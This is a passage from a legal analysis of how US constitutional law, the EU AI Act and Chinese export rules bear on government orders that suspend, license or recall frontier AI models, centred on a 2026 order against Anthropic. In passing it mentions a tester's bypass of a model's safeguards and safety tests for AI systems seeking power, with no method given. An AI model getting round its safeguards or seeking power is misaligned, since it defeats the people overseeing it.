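The Court relaxed the rules somewhat for business licences. *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990) concerned a city's licences for sex shops and similar businesses. Six justices agreed that the system lacked adequate safeguards. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* explains, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion required a short time limit and prompt court review, but did not require the city to start the court case or bear the burden of proof. She reasoned that the city was checking applicants' general qualifications rather than the content of their speech, and that a business has a strong reason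 to sue if it can't open without a licence. Only two other justices joined that part of her opinion, and three more wanted all the safeguards.

A large AI company can probably afford to sue, but a graduate student who wants to publish a small modified model might give up instead. A law that covers both should therefore require the government to go to court.

Some content-neutral permit schemes don't need *Freedman*'s safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit requirement for park events with more than 50 people, which a group that wanted to legalise marijuana had challenged. Officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse only on thirteen listed grounds, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. The Court still required clear standards and effective court review.

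A compute threshold arguably falls under the *Thomas* exception because it is also content-neutral. But a park permit mainly controls when and where people can gather, and two rallies can't use the same lawn at once. Publishing weights doesn't prevent anyone else from publishing. A court might therefore apply *Thomas* to a short delay but not to a permanent ban.

### Whether an AI licence can survive

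Mark and Scher conclude that limits on API access or the release of weights can survive as administrative prior restraints. For that to hold, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. They argue that safety tests are meant to prevent dangerous conduct, such as an AI system seeking power or helping to make weapons, not to suppress opinions.

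If a court decides that a model's weights or answers are protected speech, however, fair procedure alone would not be enough, and the restriction would also have to pass the relevant level of scrutiny. The safeguards in *Freedman* were there to separate obscene films, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, from protected ones. Brennan, who wrote that opinion, explained in the Pentagon Papers case that it did not justify temporary bans on speech that everyone agreed was protected.

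A licence without clear standards or a deadline would be hard to defend on any of these theories. If an agency could refuse any model that is "contrary to the national interest", an official could reject a model because its answers embarrassed the President and then cite security. The developer would struggle to prove the real reason, because the standard would be too vague to show that the official had misapplied it. Without a deadline, an official could also block a model by postponing the decision indefinitely. Developers might respond by training their models to avoid criticising the government.

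*Freedman* lets people challenge a licensing system without first applying for a licence. The June order against Anthropic had two defects, since it set neither an end date nor a standard for getting a licence. EFF adds that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing, which made it harder to see what standard officials were applying.

The FRONTIER Act is much better on standards, but it could take 45 days for a judge to consider the evidence, which is close to the delay that the Court rejected in *Teitel*. If a court treated a provisional order under the act as a content-based restraint on speech, the government would be at serious risk of losing.

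### A 60-day hold on publishing weights

Suppose Congress requires anyone who wants to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to send CAISI a copy and wait 60 days. CAISI tests the model and warns software companies about flaws it finds. CAISI can't refuse permission or extend the wait. Meanwhile, the developer can sell access to the model and publish papers about it.

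The 60-day hold is content-neutral, because it depends on computation and Congress's stated aim is to prevent hacking, so it faces intermediate scrutiny. Preventing serious attacks is clearly an important interest, so the dispute would be about whether the hold does enough to prevent them.

The government would have trouble justifying a 60-day wait as a head start for defenders. If each fix takes eight weeks, as in the earlier example, then before the weights came out companies could fix only the flaws found in the first four days. Testing is a better justification. Preliminary results on Kimi K3 took only a week, so the government would need evidence that a full test takes longer, perhaps because testers have to remove the safeguards and retrain the model. It wouldn't have to prove that 60 days was the shortest possible wait.

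The hold is also a prior restraint. The government's strongest precedent is *Thomas*, because the hold is neutral, ends automatically and gives no official a way to favour one developer over another. A court would probably uphold it on that basis. But if the court decided that *Thomas* covers only places like parks and applied *Freedman* instead, the hold would probably fail, because 60 days is longer than the period in *Teitel* and no judge is involved.

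Congress could reduce this risk by choosing a 30-day hold. It could also let developers submit a model well before its planned release, as *Freedman* suggested for films. A developer that launched the hosted version first could then wait out the hold without delaying the planned release of the weights.

The result changes if one fact about the hold changes.

| Change to the hold | Likely result | Reason |
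|---|---|---|
| It covers only models that give useful answers about biological weapons | Probably fails as written | The trigger is content, and 60 days without a judge is too long |
| It covers only models that can break into a test network | Probably survives | The trigger is an action, and fewer harmless models have to wait |
| CAISI can extend it whenever it wants more time | Probably fails | There is no standard or end date |
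| CAISI can permanently refuse publication | Uncertain | The rule is now a ban, so *Thomas* may not apply |
| Equally capable weights are already public | Could fail for that model | Waiting may prevent few attacks |
| CAISI waives it for models that praise the government | Fails | Officials are favouring a viewpoint |
| The developer must also hold back its research paper | Probably fails | The rule now stops ordinary scientific writing |
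| It also blocks hosted access | Harder to defend | Users lose lawful answers, although the host could filter dangerous ones |

Congress could save the biology version by adding prompt court review. CAISI might have 14 days to approve the release of the weights or ask a court to block it, and the court might have another 14 days to decide. The government would have to prove that the model gives substantial help with a listed weapon and that people can't easily get that help elsewhere. This would satisfy *Freedman*'s procedural rules and give the government a reasonable chance of surviving strict scrutiny.

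The power to refuse permanently is harder to justify, because even a fair hearing can't make weak evidence sufficient. A court would be more likely to uphold a refusal that expired after six months unless CAISI tested the model again. By then defenders might have fixed the relevant flaws, or a foreign developer might have published a similar model. The government would have to show that blocking this one still reduced the danger.

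## Giving notice, a hearing, compensation and court review

A restriction that satisfies the First Amendment can still fail because of how the government imposed it. The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to provide due process, the Fourteenth requires the same of states, and courts apply precedents under one amendment to the other. Both levels of government must also pay just compensation when they take private property for public use. The remedies against the two levels of government differ more than these rules do. If state officials unlawfully shut down a model, the developer can sometimes sue them for damages under a federal civil rights statute. No such statute covers federal officials, so a developer that wins against the federal government usually gets only an end to the restriction.

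The government doesn't have to hear everyone affected by a general rule. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that Denver landowners had no right to individual hearings when the state raised property valuations across the whole city. A law covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is similar, but if an order stops one company's model, the government must normally hear that company.

### What a developer or customer can lose

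Anyone claiming a right to a hearing must first show a loss of property or liberty. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that his hope for another year did not give him a legal claim to one, so the university owed him no hearing.

The developer of a model already on sale owns the weights and has contracts with paying customers. State law protects both, so the developer's interest is more than a hope. The government would reply that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, as the Supreme Court held in a 1904 case about imported tea. That is a good answer to an order blocking new foreign sales, but a weaker one when, as in June, the developer can comply only by cutting off Americans too.

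Officials may also deprive a company of liberty by publicly branding it in a way that shuts it out of its business. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Lin found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

Whether a developer has a protected interest in a model awaiting release depends on the statute. If the law says the agency "shall" approve any model that scores below a set level, a developer whose model qualifies has a legal claim to approval. If the agency "may" approve the models it likes, the developer's position is closer to Roth's. But a drafter who chose "may" to avoid hearings would give the agency open-ended discretion, which makes a licence vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, though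 a developer that has spent heavily might claim one. They advise Congress to make licences expire, so that no developer gains an indefinite entitlement.

Customers have the weakest claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials ended a nursing home's eligibility for public health funding, so many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Legion LegalTech, whose software stopped working in June, was in much the same position. The order directly covered its Canadian programmers in Canada, but they cannot rely on either due process or the First Amendment.

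### An order that takes effect within hours

Once a company shows that it has something to lose, a court decides how much process it should get. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which officials stopped a man's disability benefits without a hearing. Courts weigh three factors:

1. how important the private interest is;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
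3. how important the government's interest is, and how much the extra safeguards would burden it.

Eldridge lost, largely because he could respond in writing before the payments stopped and collect the missed payments if he later won.

The June order against Anthropic gave the company much less. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation. Anthropic's private interest was large, and its losses were harder to repair than Eldridge's because the government doesn't reimburse lost sales. The risk of a mistake was also high if, as Anthropic says, officials relied on a bypass that they had described to the company only verbally. An hour with Anthropic's engineers might have shown which flaws the bypass exposed and whether rival models could find them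 too.

The government's interest in preventing a serious attack could outweigh both of these, but only if it needed to act that evening. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has let officials act first in emergencies. In a 1908 case, it let Chicago seize food it considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. They expect courts to allow the same for a dangerous model if there is evidence of an impending emergency. Without that evidence, *Bell v. Burson* (1971) is a better guide. Georgia suspended uninsured drivers' licences after accidents without first asking whether they might have been at fault. The Supreme Court held that the drivers were entitled to a hearing on that question before the suspension.

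A government that restricts a company before giving it a hearing must still provide one promptly. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close a dangerous surface mine. The law required an answer within five days if the operator asked for temporary relief. But in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days without guaranteeing a prompt hearing. The Court found the lack of that guarantee unconstitutional because he could have served the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, three days longer than the trainer's suspension.

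*Mathews* sets no fixed deadlines. These would be reasonable ones for a hosted model:

| What officials know | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is using the model in a serious attack | A phone call, if there is time | Written reasons within a day; a hearing within five days |
| A tester has found a bypass, but nobody is known to be misusing it | Give the developer the evidence and two or three days to answer or repair the flaw | A hearing within a week |
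| Tests raise doubts about a model due out next month | A full written exchange and a hearing | Ordinary appeal |

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency that would spend up to 72 hours checking a claimed danger, then issue a temporary order and reach a written determination within 30 days. Three days is realistic only if the testers already know the model, so Rasser would also have the agency test models before release. CAISI, which would provide the technical staff, has only about 30 people. The timetable should be changed to let officials act immediately during an attack and to give the developer a hearing well before day 30, since the whole June shutdown lasted less than 30 days.

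### Evidence the government wants to keep secret

A hearing is of little use to a developer that doesn't know the case against it. The leading decision on this point is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, considered the purchase a threat, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell.

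Ralls had presented evidence to CFIUS without being told what CFIUS was concerned about, and the court held that this was not enough. At a minimum, the government had to tell Ralls what it was doing, give it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, as the National Law Review explains. The government did not have to disclose classified evidence. When the case returned to the trial court, the government had to produce its unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Ralls never won the right to keep the wind farms, and it settled in 2015.

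*Ralls* would help a developer in Anthropic's position even if, as David Sacks says, officials first asked the company to fix the bypass. A conversation doesn't meet the *Ralls* minimum if the company can't see the evidence. Amazon's researchers reportedly found the bypass, so their findings were probably unclassified, at least at first, and Anthropic would have had a strong claim to see them.

If the government instead relies on its own classified tests, it could still give the developer an unclassified summary, or show the full results to someone with a security clearance. The Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the Treasury should have considered these options before it withheld classified evidence from an Islamic charity accused of supporting terrorism. These options suit AI developers well, because some already do classified work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California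 noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The government also has less reason to keep a bypass secret from the developer than from the public, because the developer already has the model and needs the exact prompts to repair its safeguards. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, suggests that the government disclose a bypass confidentially, give the company a set time to fix it, and restrict the model only if the repair fails. Security researchers usually report software flaws this way, and it would have been a sensible first step in June.

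The procurement statute that the Pentagon used against Anthropic already has a rule for urgent cases. An agency head may delay notice after determining that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards. The agency head must also find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In September the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim under that statute, and the company has asked the full court to reconsider. A law on frontier models could copy the notice and written-finding requirements, ideally with a fixed number of days in place of "as soon as practicable".

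### Vague standards and single targets

Due process also forbids the government from punishing people under a rule too vague to follow. The June order was clear about what Anthropic must not do, so if the company had ignored the order, a vagueness defence would have been weak. The order's lack of an end date or a licensing standard raises procedural and free speech problems more than a vagueness problem.

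A law that punished the release of an "unsafe" model without defining the word would be much more vulnerable, as would a penalty for conduct that officials had previously treated as lawful. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two television networks because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after their broadcasts. BIS had told cloud companies in 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export, so it couldn't fairly have fined Anthropic for serving foreigners in the three days before the letter arrived.

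R Street complains that the same bypass worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet the government restricted only Anthropic. A company can challenge such unequal treatment even if it belongs to no protected group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue because she alleged that the village had no rational reason for the difference.

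Mark and Scher think an AI developer is very unlikely to win such a case, and they are probably right. The government needs only a rational reason, such as test results showing that the bypass unlocked more in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5. Mark and Scher advise regulators to record that evidence at the time. If officials have no such record and have publicly attacked the company, a First Amendment retaliation claim is usually a better choice for the developer, because the officials' motive is central to that claim.

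The Constitution also bars Congress and the states from passing a "bill of attainder", a law that punishes a named party without a trial. Naming a company doesn't by itself make a law invalid. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky's antivirus products, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the law because it protected government networks rather than punishing the company. Courts generally apply this rule only to legislation, so it wouldn't have helped Anthropic against a letter from Lutnick. The rule could matter if Congress banned "Anthropic's Mythos models" by name. A law that set a danger threshold for every developer would avoid the issue.

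### What ECRA keeps out of court

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally lets a court overturn an agency's decision for being arbitrary, poorly explained or beyond the agency's powers. But section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's rules on public comment, agency hearings and court review. Moloney (2025) finds that the Bureau of Industry and Security's decisions to blacklist foreign companies often lack transparency, take a long time and face limited court review.

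The exemption does not cover civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after notice and a hearing. A developer could in theory ignore an order and challenge it when BIS tried to impose a fine. Few would risk this, because a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

A developer can still sue on the ground that an order is *ultra vires* (beyond the agency's legal power), but the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. Commerce had blacklisted a Chinese spinning mill over forced labour. The mill argued that ECRA's blacklist section referred to a list of dangers, such as weapons and terrorism, that did not include human rights abuses. The court replied that another section let Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute.

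To win, the mill had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition. An ordinary mistake in reading the statute would not have been enough. The court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security. FedEx had lost a similar challenge to an export rule eleven days earlier, partly because of that deference, according to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

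This standard would make it harder for a developer to win a dispute like the one in June. The limits on the military-intelligence power are in BIS's own regulations, and the court in *Changji* doubted that breaking a regulation could ever make an action *ultra vires*. BIS's cloud opinions carry even less weight. A developer would do better to rely on ECRA's own definition of an export, or on its requirement that agencies identify an emerging technology before Commerce controls it. The developer would probably win on those grounds under ordinary review, but under this test it would have to show that Commerce's reading was patently wrong, so the result is uncertain.

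Donohue (2026) argues that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security, and that the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision supports closer review. That trend would help a challenger more in a case under the APA than in an *ultra vires* case. *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, and in 2025 the Supreme Court again compared *ultra vires* claims to a "Hail Mary" pass when it rejected one against a nuclear waste licence.

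ECRA's exemption doesn't block constitutional claims. In *Ralls*, a statute put the President's decision beyond court review, but the D.C. Circuit still heard the due process claim. It required clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant to exclude such claims, and found none. A developer facing an export order may therefore have a better chance with a due process claim than with a statutory one, even if the statutory argument is stronger. But winning may only force officials to make the decision again using the proper procedure.

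The government's choice of statute also affects how closely courts review a restriction. When the Commerce Department carries out an order under IEEPA, courts can review its decision under the APA, as they did with TikTok in 2020. Export controls get less review, so officials who expect a lawsuit have a reason to call a restriction an export control even if another law fits better. Congress should remove that incentive by applying the same review to any order that stops a model.

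### Customers' lawsuits and withdrawn orders

Customers can sometimes sue when the developer won't. To have standing, they must show an injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. Legion said that losing access was making its business less viable, according to Rasser, and that is clearly an injury.

The government could argue that Anthropic caused Legion's injury, because the order restricted only foreigners and the company chose to switch the models off for everyone. That argument would probably fail, because Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users and its choice was a predictable response to the order. In 2025 the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge a rule that applied only to carmakers, since the rule would obviously reduce fuel sales. Legion could also show that a ruling against the order would help, because Anthropic restored Fable 5 a day after the government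 lifted the controls. Even with standing, Legion would still have faced the *ultra vires* test, with little hope of a due process claim of its own.

Many cases end because the government withdraws the order and a court finds nothing left to decide. A court can still hear the case if the restriction was too short to litigate fully and the same party can reasonably expect another. The D.C. Circuit, which ordinarily treats anything under two years as too short, applied this exception in *Ralls* to a temporary CFIUS order that the President's order had replaced. A court can also continue if the government stopped voluntarily but hasn't shown that it won't start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man's case proceed even though officials had taken him off the No Fly List and said they had no current plans to put him back.

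Legion could have used both arguments if it hadn't dropped its suit, because Lutnick had said the controls might return. A ruling would have clarified the law for every other customer, but Legion probably wouldn't have received compensation for the 18 days it lost.

### When a ban requires compensation

A claim under the takings clause is for money, so a company can still pursue it after the government withdraws an order. The company would normally bring the claim in the Court of Federal Claims. Mark and Scher note that a developer might be entitled to compensation because of its investment if the government restricts its model, but they do not try to resolve the question.

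The government has to pay if it physically takes property for its own use. When it only restricts what an owner can do, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the restriction upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took.

A short suspension would almost certainly not count as a taking under this test. Suppose a developer expects to sell a model as its flagship for 120 days, earning the same amount each day, and the government suspends sales for 18 of those days. The developer loses 15% of that revenue. In 2011 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in these cases, held that an 18% loss was too small, and courts rarely order payment for a loss below 50%. In 2002 the Supreme Court also held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe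 was not automatically a taking.

Whether the government would owe compensation for a permanent ban is harder to predict. Its best precedents concern guns. Mitchell Arms had federal permits to import semi-automatic rifles, which officials revoked in 1989 after deciding that the rifles had no sporting purpose. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit refused compensation because the company still owned its rifles and its hope of selling them in the United States had always depended on permits that the government could withdraw. In *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996), the same court used that reasoning to reject claims by importers whose permits became useless when President Clinton banned imports of Chinese munitions.

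These cases would probably defeat a claim over a refused export licence, because the developer would keep its weights and could still sell access at home. They fit a ban on domestic sales less well, because Mitchell Arms needed permission from the start, whereas American developers have invested billions without needing a licence to offer a model. But the Supreme Court has warned owners of commercial goods that new regulation may make those goods worthless. In 1928 it let Virginia destroy cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. A court that accepted the evidence of danger would probably treat a ban on a model that helps people make pathogens much the same way.

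| What the government does | Must it pay? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends a hosted model for 18 days | Almost certainly not | The loss is small and temporary |
| Refuses a licence to export weights | Probably not | *Mitchell Arms* |
| Permanently bans all sale of a model that needed no licence | Possibly | Large loss and upset expectations, weighed against the danger |
| Makes a customer's contract useless | Almost certainly not | The government hasn't taken the contract |
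| Copies the weights for its own use | Probably | It has taken something of value for itself |

The rule about customers' contracts comes from *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output. Omnia had a valuable contract to buy some of that steel, but the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract rather than taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing.

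The government might also argue that an order it had no power to issue can't be a taking, since the Constitution requires payment only for authorised acts. The Federal Circuit weakened that defence in 2024 when it let landlords seek compensation for a pandemic eviction ban even though the agency had exceeded its authority. A developer could therefore challenge an order's legality in one court and seek payment in another, though timing rules can prevent it from pursuing both cases at once.

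### Trade secrets handed over for testing

Testing a model, unlike stopping it, might reveal how it works. The developer may have to give officials the model's weights, training methods or safety filters, all of which can be trade secrets.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a new law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose some of the company's research and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that the company's rights depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted its data. The law guaranteed confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so the government could owe compensation for breaching it. After 1978, applicants knew from the law how the agency would use their data, so a company that still applied couldn't claim a taking.

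A testing law should therefore state in advance who will see the weights and what they may do with them. If Congress promised secrecy and CAISI later gave the weights to a defence contractor, the developer would have a strong claim for compensation. If the law instead warned that the weights might be shared, the claim would be weaker but might still succeed. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit the government could give farmers in exchange for part of their crop. A developer could say the same about selling access to an ordinary chatbot. The government would have a better reply if the model could help someone make a weapon, because *Monsanto* also concerned permission to sell a dangerous product.

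### The contents of an order that could survive

The wording of an order can't create a power that Congress hasn't granted. If a statute authorises the restriction, an order against a hosted model should contain the following.

1. The section of the statute that officials are using, and why this model or service falls within it.
2. The danger, described specifically: who could do what with the model, and how soon.
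3. The unclassified evidence, including any prompts that bypass the safeguards. If some evidence is classified, the order should summarise it and offer the rest to the developer's cleared staff.
4. What the model adds to those already available, and why any rival with the same flaw is not covered. Maldonado would require the government to show that open-weight and foreign models don't already offer the ability.
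5. The narrowest restriction that would work, such as blocking exploit-writing while leaving other uses alone, and the reasons officials rejected milder ones.
6. The time at which the order takes effect. If officials gave no notice, they should explain what they expected to happen during the delay.
7. A hearing within five days, before someone who did not issue the order, at which the government has to prove its case.
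8. A test that the developer can pass to end the restriction. For example, the order might end once government testers have tried the reported bypass and close variants 200 times without success. Officials should have three days to respond to a proposed repair.
9. An automatic end date, perhaps after 14 days, with renewal only on new written findings. Rasser would also have an order lapse if officials miss a deadline.
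10. Limits on who may see the developer's weights and other secrets, and a date for returning or destroying them.
11. The route of appeal and its deadline. Under ECRA an agency can offer only an internal appeal, so Congress would have to provide for full court review, including the power to suspend the order while the case continues.

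## Restricting models in the European Union and China

American officials have had to adapt older laws to frontier models, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a general-purpose model off the market. China is using export law, as the United States did in June, but China's draft rules control transfers of a model's technology and do not restrict most ordinary use from abroad.

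### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The open model in the earlier example used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Training it on another 3.4 trillion tokens would bring it above the threshold.

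A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users. The FRONTIER Act grants no equivalent power.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, but they don't need approval before release. The Act applies to foreign developers that offer a model in the EU, and its preamble lists both APIs and downloads as ways of doing so. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that an answer sent from a server in the United States is an export.

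### From an information request to a recall

The Commission can take four steps, and each of the first three can begin with an informal dialogue:

1. Under Article 91, it asks the developer for documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it evaluates the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts.
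3. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses any of this.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million.

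Article 93 lets the Commission demand risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It doesn't set that condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article lets the Commission recall a model without evaluating it first. Doing so would be unwise, since a court would ask how officials knew that nothing milder would work. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

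If the Commission had faced the Fable 5 dispute with these powers, it could have demanded the evidence of the bypass, tested the bypass through the API and required Anthropic to block exploit-writing for European users. It would have had no reason to distinguish between those users by nationality.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The proposal did not change Article 93 or its start date.

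No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 is publicly known as of early December 2026, but European officials have restricted hosted models under privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek in January 2025, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights.

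Developers may also act before the Commission does. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice promised not to proceed with a model if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. The code, which Meta declined to sign, lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses.

### Where the open-source exemption stops

The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its documentation requirements. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or forbid commercial use, so some open-weight models don't qualify.

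A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there. It still has to respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. Publishing a model's details can replace some documentation, because outsiders can inspect the files, but it doesn't make the model less able to write an exploit. The Act's preamble says early notice matters most for models that developers plan to release openly, since the rules may be harder to enforce after release.

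### Recalling weights that people have downloaded

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but not separately for models. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. By analogy, the developer of a published model can withdraw it by deleting its download page. The developer can't recall other people's copies, so it could at most warn known users and ask Hugging Face and other platforms to remove the copies they host.

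Article 93 covers only the model's provider, so the Commission would need help from other laws and authorities to go further.

| Who has a copy | What European authorities could do |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face or another download platform | Order removal under the Digital Services Act, if the files count as illegal content |
| A company selling a chatbot built on the weights | National regulators could order it to withdraw a chatbot that poses a risk |
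| A company that fine-tuned the weights | Use Article 93 only if the company now counts as a provider |
| Someone running a private copy | Very little in practice |

The gap in the third row is larger than it looks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

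The Commission would do better to act between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights, but its procedure may be too slow. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts a measure. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights no more than eleven days after the hosted launch on 16 July. If Article 93 had been in force and the Commission had sent its notice on launch day, the ten working days would have ended on 30 July, three days after the latest planned publication date. To act in time, the Commission would have had to use an exception for urgent cases or start the procedure from Moonshot's notification before the launch.

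### Rights and court review in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and information and the freedom to conduct a business. Courts ask whether a restriction on these rights has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate, rather than choosing between strict and intermediate scrutiny. A restriction is proportionate if it can achieve its aim, goes no further than necessary and doesn't cause harm out of proportion to its benefit.

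A developer could therefore challenge a recall as a limit on its business even if a court rejected its speech claim, so the dispute over whether weights are speech is less decisive than in the United States. The business claim is weaker, though. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice said that public authorities may interfere with business freedom in many ways, and it let broadcasters show short extracts of rivals' exclusive sports coverage at almost no cost.

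The closest precedent on freedom of expression is *RT France v Council* (2022). After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU governments banned the Russian state broadcaster RT without hearing it first. The EU's General Court upheld the ban. It accepted that the situation was urgent, and stressed that the ban was temporary and reversible and that RT's staff could still report and conduct interviews. The Commission could cite the case to defend a short suspension of a hosted model that was helping attackers. The case gives much less support for a permanent recall, especially if an equally capable model remained available.

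Article 94 of the AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. If it skips the ten-day period because of urgency, it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

A developer has two months to ask the General Court to annul a measure. The Commission would struggle to argue that an Article 93 request can't be challenged because it isn't a binding decision, since developers can be fined for ignoring one. Suing doesn't suspend the measure, but the court's president can suspend it if the developer has a serious case and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Lost revenue usually isn't enough unless it threatens the company's survival. Judges give the Commission wide latitude on complex technical questions. They have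 more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

Customers would find it harder to challenge a restriction in EU courts than in American ones. A company like Legion LegalTech would generally have to show that a measure addressed to Anthropic affected it individually, in a way that set it apart from other customers. Losing the same service as other customers would probably not be enough.

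### China's registration duty

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. They took comments on the additions until 15 November. The same document, Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), also imposed a temporary registration duty that took effect on 16 October.

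Under this duty, a company must register before exporting any technology on the draft list if:

- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- it licenses the technology for use abroad;
- the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity; or
- MOFCOM tells it to register.

The registration duty also covers exports already under way. The company reports who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price. The announcement doesn't say that officials must approve a registration before the export can go ahead. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a MOFCOM spokesperson says the duty's purpose is to learn about demand for these exports and guard against potential risks.

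The clause on foreign control would cover a deal like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026 under China's foreign investment rules, and Manus abandoned it in August. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, says the case pushed China towards the new controls.

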